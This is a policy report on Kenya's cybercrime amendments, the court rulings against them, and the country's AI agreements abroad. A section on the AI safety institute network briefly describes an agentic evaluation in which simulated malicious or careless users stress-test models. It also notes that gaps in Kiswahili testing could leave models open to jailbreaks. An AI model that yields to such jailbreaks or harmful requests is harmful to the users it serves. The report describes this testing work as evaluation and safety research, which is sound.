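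In November, Kabogo told the government publication MyGov that freedom of expression "remains fully protected" and that the law did not criminalise criticism, satire or political commentary, as Etyang (2026) reported in *CS Mutua denies viral photo kneeling before President Ruto*. He said the changes were needed because of threats including deepfakes, SIM-swap fraud, crypto scams and child exploitation. TV47 Digital's *CS William Kabogo clarifies key amendments* reports that he also said the amendments did not authorise arbitrary website shutdowns.

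Kabogo was describing a broader law than the one Parliament passed. The amendments do not mention deepfakes. The bill had proposed a SIM-swap offence, but the final Act mentions SIM cards only in its definition of identity theft. The Act also contains no exception for satire, so his assurance on that point depended on how police, prosecutors and judges would read the harassment offence.

The government's spokesman, Isaac Mwaura, gave a more specific assurance about website blocking. He said on 23 October that NC4 would act only on credible evidence and with a court's approval, citing the constitutional rights to fair administrative action and a fair hearing (allAfrica). These conditions would have answered the main objection, but the Act does not require them.

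### The objections and the court rulings

In March 2025, while the bill was still in Parliament, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 asked MPs to delete the blocking clause because it gave NC4 "overbroad powers" (*Memorandum on the Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (Amendment) Bill 2024*, 2025). It also warned that NC4's role would overlap with the Communications Authority's. After the bill was signed, Human Rights Watch called for the repeal of the provisions that threatened free speech. KICTANet, the ministry's partner on its AI policy, said that blocking could damage Kenya's open digital economy, according to JURIST's *Kenya cybercrime law sparks freedom of expression concerns*.

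On 22 October 2025, before the amendments took effect, Justice Lawrence Mugambi of the High Court suspended section 27(1)(b), which contained the new words on suicide, along with sections 27(1)(c) and 27(2). He acted on a petition by the gospel musician Reuben Kigame and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, as Gitonga (2025) reported in *Relief for Kenyans as court halts implementation of controversial cybercrime law*. NC4 gained its blocking power on 4 November. On 6 November the court combined six petitions, with the Law Society of Kenya's as the lead case, and suspended that power too, according to Digital Policy Alert.

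On 2 July 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared sections 6(1)(ja) and 27(1)(b) unconstitutional. The state had argued that she could interpret the blocking power as requiring court supervision, much as Mwaura had promised. She refused, reasoning that Parliament had expressly involved the courts in a separate procedure and so must have meant NC4 to act without them here (Walter (2026), in *High Court strikes down cybercrime law allowing website blocking without court orders*). She called the power a form of prior restraint, meaning censorship before any court has found the material unlawful.

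She objected to the suicide provision because nobody could know in advance what it prohibited. A sender would have to predict a stranger's state of mind, and the petitioners argued that expressions of grief, dark humour and journalism could all lead to prosecution (Gitonga, 2026, *Not so fast*). Kabogo had a real harm in mind when he spoke of suicides, but an offence based on what is merely "likely" was a poor way to address it.

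The petitioners lost their procedural challenges. Critics thought the government had rushed the law through, since Ruto signed it hours after the death of the former prime minister Raila Odinga. Nyaundi found that the public had enough opportunity to comment. She also ruled that the bill did not need to go to the Senate because it did not concern county governments. She left the other amendments in place. Dawan Africa's *High Court blocks government’s powers to shutdown websites in Kenya* (2026) reported that the court had struck down the whole offence of cyber harassment, but ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026) lists only section 27(1)(b) as struck down.

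Four months earlier, on 6 March 2026, the Court of Appeal had struck down sections 22 and 23 of the original Act, on false publications and false information, and upheld other contested provisions. The Bloggers Association of Kenya had challenged 26 provisions, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). The judges described the two sections as "akin to unguided missiles", likely to catch people who shared something without knowing it was false (allAfrica). Section 23 had carried up to ten years in prison.

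The state is trying to restore the two offences. The Director of Public Prosecutions has appealed to the Supreme Court, and on 17 July the court gave the Speaker of the National Assembly seven days to file notice of his own appeal. Both say the March decision left a gap in the law on false publications and harmful online conduct (Supreme Court of Kenya, *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)*, 2026). The gap is narrower than they suggest, because publishing something false can still lead to a complaint or a civil case, as Ngugi (2026) points out in *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA’s Reach Against Journalists*.

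### Which rules reach AI-generated content

At least one Kenyan has been punished for AI-generated images of the President. On 5 January 2026 a court convicted Harrison Mumia of publishing "false information" and fined him Sh500,000, according to TRT Afrika's *How malicious manipulation with AI is outpacing safeguards* (2026). The charge seems to have been one of those the Court of Appeal struck down two months later, in which case prosecutors could not bring it today.

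None of the disputed provisions mentions AI. They apply to what a person does with a message, website or image, whatever tool produced it. The last column of the table is therefore an interpretation of their wording, not of decided cases.

| Provision | Status after the 2026 rulings | Possible use against AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 22 and 23: false publications and false information | Struck down in March; appeal before the Supreme Court | None unless the appeal succeeds |
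| Section 27(1)(b): includes messages likely to cause suicide | Struck down in July | None |
| Rest of section 27: other cyber harassment | Apparently in force | Threatening or "grossly offensive" fake images |
| Section 30: phishing | In force, as widened | A message using a cloned voice to obtain personal information |
| Section 6(1)(ja): blocking by NC4 | Struck down in July | None |
| Section 46A: removal or closure by court order | In force | AI-generated sexual images of children |

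The remaining harassment offence matters most for political satire. A politician may well find an image of himself in a coffin grossly offensive, and a prosecutor could argue that it meets the test whether it was made with AI or drawn by hand. Kabogo has said that satire is safe, but a minister's assurance does not bind a court. The AI Bill 2026, which a Senate committee wants to shelve, would deal with synthetic media directly.

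Politicians can also respond without going to court. In January 2026, an AI-altered photograph appeared to show Alfred Mutua, the Labour Cabinet Secretary, kneeling beside Ruto on a stage. Etyang reported that Mutua published it next to the genuine photograph, which showed him standing, and asked people to check what they shared.

### Platforms and the 2027 election

In January 2025 Kabogo also pressed social media companies to have offices in Kenya, so that the government would have "somebody to talk to" when problems arose. Mark Kaigwa, founder of the Nairobi marketing company Nendo, told Wasike that all of them except X already had one. People had used X's built-in AI tool, Grok, to make some of the coffin images.

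By March 2026, Kabogo's demands were more detailed. Three days after the Court of Appeal struck down the false-information offences, Capital FM's *CS Kabogo Pushes for Stronger TikTok Regulation Ahead of Next Elections* (2026) reported on his talks with TikTok, which he said had more than 17 million users in Kenya. He asked TikTok for assurances about its tools for detecting misinformation and coordinated disinformation campaigns before the 2027 election. He also wanted stronger age checks, a larger operation in Kenya and more investment in moderating local languages.

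The request on languages is probably the most useful of these. Automated moderation works mainly in major international languages, so it often misses harmful posts in Kenyan languages. Better moderation in those languages would also avoid some of the dangers of a broad criminal offence, although a company can remove legitimate political speech by mistake, or under pressure from a government seeking re-election. But these were only requests, and the 2025 amendments do not require platforms to check users' ages, label AI-generated content or moderate in any particular language.

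## What has Kenya sought and signed abroad on AI, data and computing power?

Kenya has mainly sought investment, skills and access to computing power abroad, and nearly everything it has signed since Kabogo took office is voluntary or preliminary. Kabogo spoke for the country at several of the meetings, but other officials signed the two best-documented agreements of 2026, a letter with Italian and Indian partners and a declaration with the American AI company Anthropic.

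### Paris, Kigali and New Delhi

Kabogo had been in office for just over three weeks when he and Philip Thigo, the Special Envoy on Technology, led the Kenyan delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Kenya had helped prepare the summit through working groups and steering committees, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. French officials said their conversations with African governments had inspired a new fund for public-interest AI projects.

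Kenya endorsed the closing statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to widen access to AI, help developing countries build their own capacity and avoid market concentration. On safety, they noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits and promised more work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information.

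Kabogo seems to have missed the next summit, in Kigali in April 2025. Wanjala (2025) complained in *Kenya Unveils Ambitious AI Strategy for 2025-2030* that neither the president nor the ICT Cabinet Secretary attended, and asked how serious Kenya was. But Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, represented the country, as Etyang (2025) reported in *Mudavadi*. Since Mudavadi is the more senior minister, Kabogo's absence is weak evidence that the government did not care.

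It is unclear whether Kenya signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the summit. People Daily's opinion article *Why Kenya's decision not to sign Africa's AI Declaration is risky* reported that it did not, and quoted an official at the data protection office who said Kenya's position was "still undergoing inter-ministerial review". AI Expo Africa's copy, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Kenya as a signatory. The list is better evidence, particularly as the article, published a week after the national strategy's launch, wrongly describes the strategy as unfinished. But the list includes 52 countries, almost the whole continent, while the article reported just over 30, so Kenya may have joined after the summit.

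There is less doubt that Kenya endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, from the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists Kenya among 92 countries and organisations that endorsed it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave an earlier total of 88, and its partial list did not include Kenya. The article describes how India shifted attention from the dangers of the most advanced models, a main concern of earlier summits, to AI's uses in development. This suited Kenya, whose strategy has the same emphasis. The declaration's initiatives are voluntary, and its passage on security relies on technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks.

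### The letter with Italy and India

Kabogo also attended the signing in New Delhi of an agreement between Kenya, India and Italy. Two official accounts describe it so differently that they could be about separate documents. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Italy, India, and Kenya strengthen collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* describes a letter of intent on AI infrastructure, with Kabogo and two other ministers representing their countries. The Kenyan Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) describes a programme to spread voice-enabled AI.

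The two accounts almost certainly describe the same document. Both call it a letter of strategic intent, place it at the same summit, name the same three ministers and tie it to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a partnership between Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The embassy mentions voice AI in African languages, and the ministry mentions affordable computing power.

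According to the ministry, Kabogo witnessed the letter and Mary Kerema, its secretary for ICT and the digital economy, signed it for Kenya. Eva Spina of Italy's enterprise ministry also signed. The Indian signatory was Shankar Maruwada, who heads the EkStep Foundation, so India's government witnessed the letter but did not sign it.

The partners want to bring AI to farming, health, education and public services, especially where internet connections are poor. A working group will oversee the first 15 uses, and the longer-term goal is 100 "AI Diffusion Pathways" by 2030. The ministry does not define a pathway clearly enough for anyone to count them, and neither account gives a budget.

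The letter followed the Nairobi AI Forum earlier that month, where Kabogo and Thigo both spoke, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026). The ministry credits the forum with giving African developers immediate access to computing resources, which is a more tangible benefit than anything in the letter.

### Kabogo's speeches and Thigo's warning

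Three of Kabogo's speeches and statements from 2025 give a fair idea of his priorities abroad. *AI must be used as a bridge to opportunities* (Oruta, 2025) reports his speech to officials from the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of states in the Horn of Africa and East Africa. He also issued a *Policy Statement* at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. *Kenya pledges people-centred digital future at global summit* (Kisia, 2025) reports that Stephen Isaboke, the Principal Secretary for broadcasting, read Kabogo's statement to the UN General Assembly for him.

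| Occasion | Access and development | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| IGAD seminar on AI and cybersecurity, Nairobi, June 2025 | AI as "a bridge to opportunity"; digital programmes that include women, young people and marginalised groups | Deeper inequality; cyber incidents, for which he wanted common rules and real-time sharing of intelligence |
| ITU development conference, Baku, November 2025 | Mobile coverage for nearly 800,000 people; over $300 million for broadband; a target of 1,450 digital hubs | A passing reference to cybersecurity; nothing on AI |
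| UN General Assembly review of digital cooperation, New York, December 2025 | The same hubs; digital skills; science and technology programmes for women and girls | Online harm to children and other vulnerable users |

All three are mostly about access. In Baku, Kabogo mentioned AI only once, when he named the national strategy. The conference was about connectivity, which partly explains this. But the IGAD seminar was about AI and security, and he still treated AI mainly as a matter of who benefits. He championed "Afro-centric and ethical AI" there without explaining what it would rule out.

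The risks he raises come from criminals or from unequal access. He does not discuss AI systems that fail or behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Thigo focused more on risk in an August 2026 interview with Capital FM, which allAfrica republished. He said the "number one risk" was that people were "outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines". His other two concerns were children's safety and the exclusion of people who cannot keep up with the speed of change.

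Kabogo and Thigo differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Thigo used "loss of human agency" to mean that people would stop thinking for themselves, not that AI systems might escape human control, and his remedy was for people to understand the technology better. His worry about exclusion is close to Kabogo's worry about a new digital divide.

In December 2025, Kenya led countries at the UN Environment Assembly in adopting the first global resolution to connect AI governance with environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. In the same report, Thigo described Kenya as "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology", and Kabogo had described it in similar terms at the strategy's launch.

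### Kenya in the network of AI safety institutes

Kenya does its most technical work on AI risk through a network it joined before Kabogo became minister. In November 2024, Thigo represented the country in San Francisco at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* called Kenya the first and only African member. Kenya was still a member in December 2025, when the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government, which now coordinates it.

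The other members had an institute when they joined or soon afterwards. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* noted in August 2025 that all of them had set up a dedicated body. The network's reports credit a "Kenya AISI" (AI Safety Institute), but the Kenyan government's own 2026 roadmap lists the institute as still to be established. The name presumably refers to a team of officials and researchers without a legal mandate or, as far as the strategy shows, a budget.

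That team contributed the Kiswahili section of a joint test of language models in several languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), many answers mixed Kiswahili with English, some misread the prompt, and some were safe but inconsistent in quality.

The next exercise tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes three kinds of simulated user: one with clearly malicious aims, one who gives ambiguous or risky instructions in good faith, and one whose ordinary request could cause harm if the agent acted carelessly. Two models served as the agents and two others judged them.

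*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the network's three published joint tests. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks. For the test of AI agents, its researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The records do not show Kenya running any of the models.

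Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They use Kenya's institute as an example of "extractive collaboration", in which a participant supplies data or tasks for other people's evaluations. The label is a little harsh, since Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of the report, and Adan and colleagues accept that the division of work does not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the test alone. But they identify a practical weakness. If Kenya's public services came to depend on a foreign model, the government would need to be able to test each new version without waiting for a joint exercise.

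The tests also leave gaps in Kiswahili. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls Kenya's material on agents methodologically serious, but finds that it covers none of the paper's six categories of harm. A model could therefore do well on the fraud tasks and still produce dangerous content when asked in Kiswahili, or fail to resist a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safeguards. The paper also reports that AI judges' verdicts differed most from those of humans in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. Automated scoring is therefore less reliable in Kiswahili, which makes Kenyan annotators more valuable.

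### The Anthropic and Hoover agreements

On 22 September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the Principal Secretary for Foreign Affairs, signed for the government in New York, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, signed for the company. Thigo was a witness. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026), the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation with other relevant institutions. Kabogo's ministry does not lead the cooperation but could be one of these institutions.

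The declaration covers training, research, uses of AI in public services, safety and evaluation, and applications in education and health. It is an umbrella agreement, so individual ministries and agencies still have to negotiate their own programmes. It does not appear to commit either side to spending a particular sum.

Under the declaration, Kenyan law, including its data protection and cybersecurity rules, would govern any access to or use of government data under later programmes. The declaration also leaves Kenya's authority over its public data intact. Thigo said the partnership would promote innovation that "respects data sovereignty".

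These terms protect Kenya's legal position but give it no control over the models. Anthropic decides what its models cost, when to replace them and who may use them. A hospital system built on Claude could keep every patient record under Kenyan law and still stop working if the company withdrew the service. The section on evaluation raises a related problem, which is that Kenyan researchers will not be independent in the sense Adan and colleagues mean if they can test Anthropic's models only with access that Anthropic grants. Later agreements could reduce both problems, for example by guaranteeing the freedom to publish test results and requiring notice before Anthropic withdraws a model.

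Kenya signed another framework the same month, with the Emerging Markets Working Group of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the framework runs for five years and is meant to apply data and AI to policy. The first project is monitoring El Niño, the Pacific warming pattern that can bring floods to East Africa. This agreement should be easier to judge than the broader ones because it starts with one defined problem.

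### Europe, data transfers and data sovereignty

Kabogo has been more directly involved in Kenya's dealings with the European Union. On 18 March 2026, he and Renate Nikolay, a senior European Commission official, launched a regular Digital Dialogue in Nairobi, the EU's first with an African country, according to the EU Delegation to Kenya's *EU and Kenya launch first Digital Dialogue to deepen technology cooperation* (2026). The subjects included telecoms networks, AI and digital public services.

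Kenya was also negotiating for an EU adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without extra safeguards. For example, a German insurer that wants a Nairobi call centre to handle its customers' claims currently needs additional legal safeguards in place before it can send the records. An adequacy decision would remove that requirement and make it easier for Kenyan firms to compete for such work.

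The ODPC, Kenya's data protection office, and the European Commission's justice department began talks on a data adequacy deal in 2024. When President Ruto visited Brussels in June 2026, the EU noted a "positive assessment so far", according to the Commission's *EU and Kenya strengthen partnership* (2026). On 16 November, Commissioner Michael McGrath and Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's outgoing Data Commissioner, announced that the technical talks had concluded, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Their *Joint press statement* (2026) describes the deal as the first such partnership between the EU and Africa.

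Neither side has adopted its decision yet, so the German insurer still needs its safeguards (Musoba, 2026). In *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*, Musoba quotes John Tanui, the Principal Secretary for ICT, on the purpose of the talks: "to expand trade, attract investment and create jobs in Kenya".

That purpose is in tension with the national strategy's call for stronger rules on keeping data in the country. The adequacy arrangement would be mutual, so it would also make it easier to send Kenyans' personal data to Europe. The government could pursue both aims by requiring local storage only for certain records, such as health or security files, and letting ordinary commercial data move, but it would have to specify which records must stay.

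"Data sovereignty" covers several kinds of control in these documents. The strategy addresses where data is stored, and the Anthropic declaration addresses whose law applies to it. The letter with Italy and India refers to "data ownership" and to AI infrastructure led by Africans, which raises the question of who owns the machines. Kenya could achieve one of these without the others. A foreign company's data centre in Kenya would keep data in the country, but the company would still set the prices and decide who gets capacity.

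Kenya's claim to control is weakest on ownership. The Microsoft and G42 package, which includes a planned geothermal-powered data centre, depends on foreign capital and a foreign cloud provider. The chips would also come from abroad, subject to the export controls and prices that the strategy identifies as concerns. The Blue Raman submarine cable, which the EU and Kenya hope to extend to the Kenyan coast, is a Google-led project, according to ITWeb Africa's *EU, Kenya deepen technology cooperation*.

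At the second round of their Digital Dialogue, in Brussels on 23 and 24 November, the EU and Kenya agreed to explore an open-access computing facility for Kenyan start-ups, smaller companies and research institutes, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*. They also discussed "sovereign data centres" and agreed to link European AI centres with Kenyan partners, starting with uses in agriculture and language diversity.

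Musoba reported that the investment plans would add 3,000 kilometres of overhead fibre, connect 3,000 public sites such as schools and clinics, and bring Wi-Fi to 400 remote communities. Williams (2026), in *EU and Kenya launch digital roadmap and move towards data adequacy*, points out that the joint announcement does not specify who will fund particular works or when they will be finished. The computing facility is at an even earlier stage and has no site, operator or terms of access.

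African governments have asked for more than this. In May 2026 the Africa Forward summit called for investment across "the full digital and AI stack", which runs from power and chips to models and applications, People Daily reported. Thigo has proposed the cheaper option of sharing computing power. He told Capital FM that not every sector needs its own data centre, and that sharing would lower the cost for users such as smallholder farmers, who could not otherwise afford it. A shared facility is also the more realistic way for Kenya to gain some control, provided that Kenyan institutions help decide who may use it and can keep it running after the foreign funding ends.
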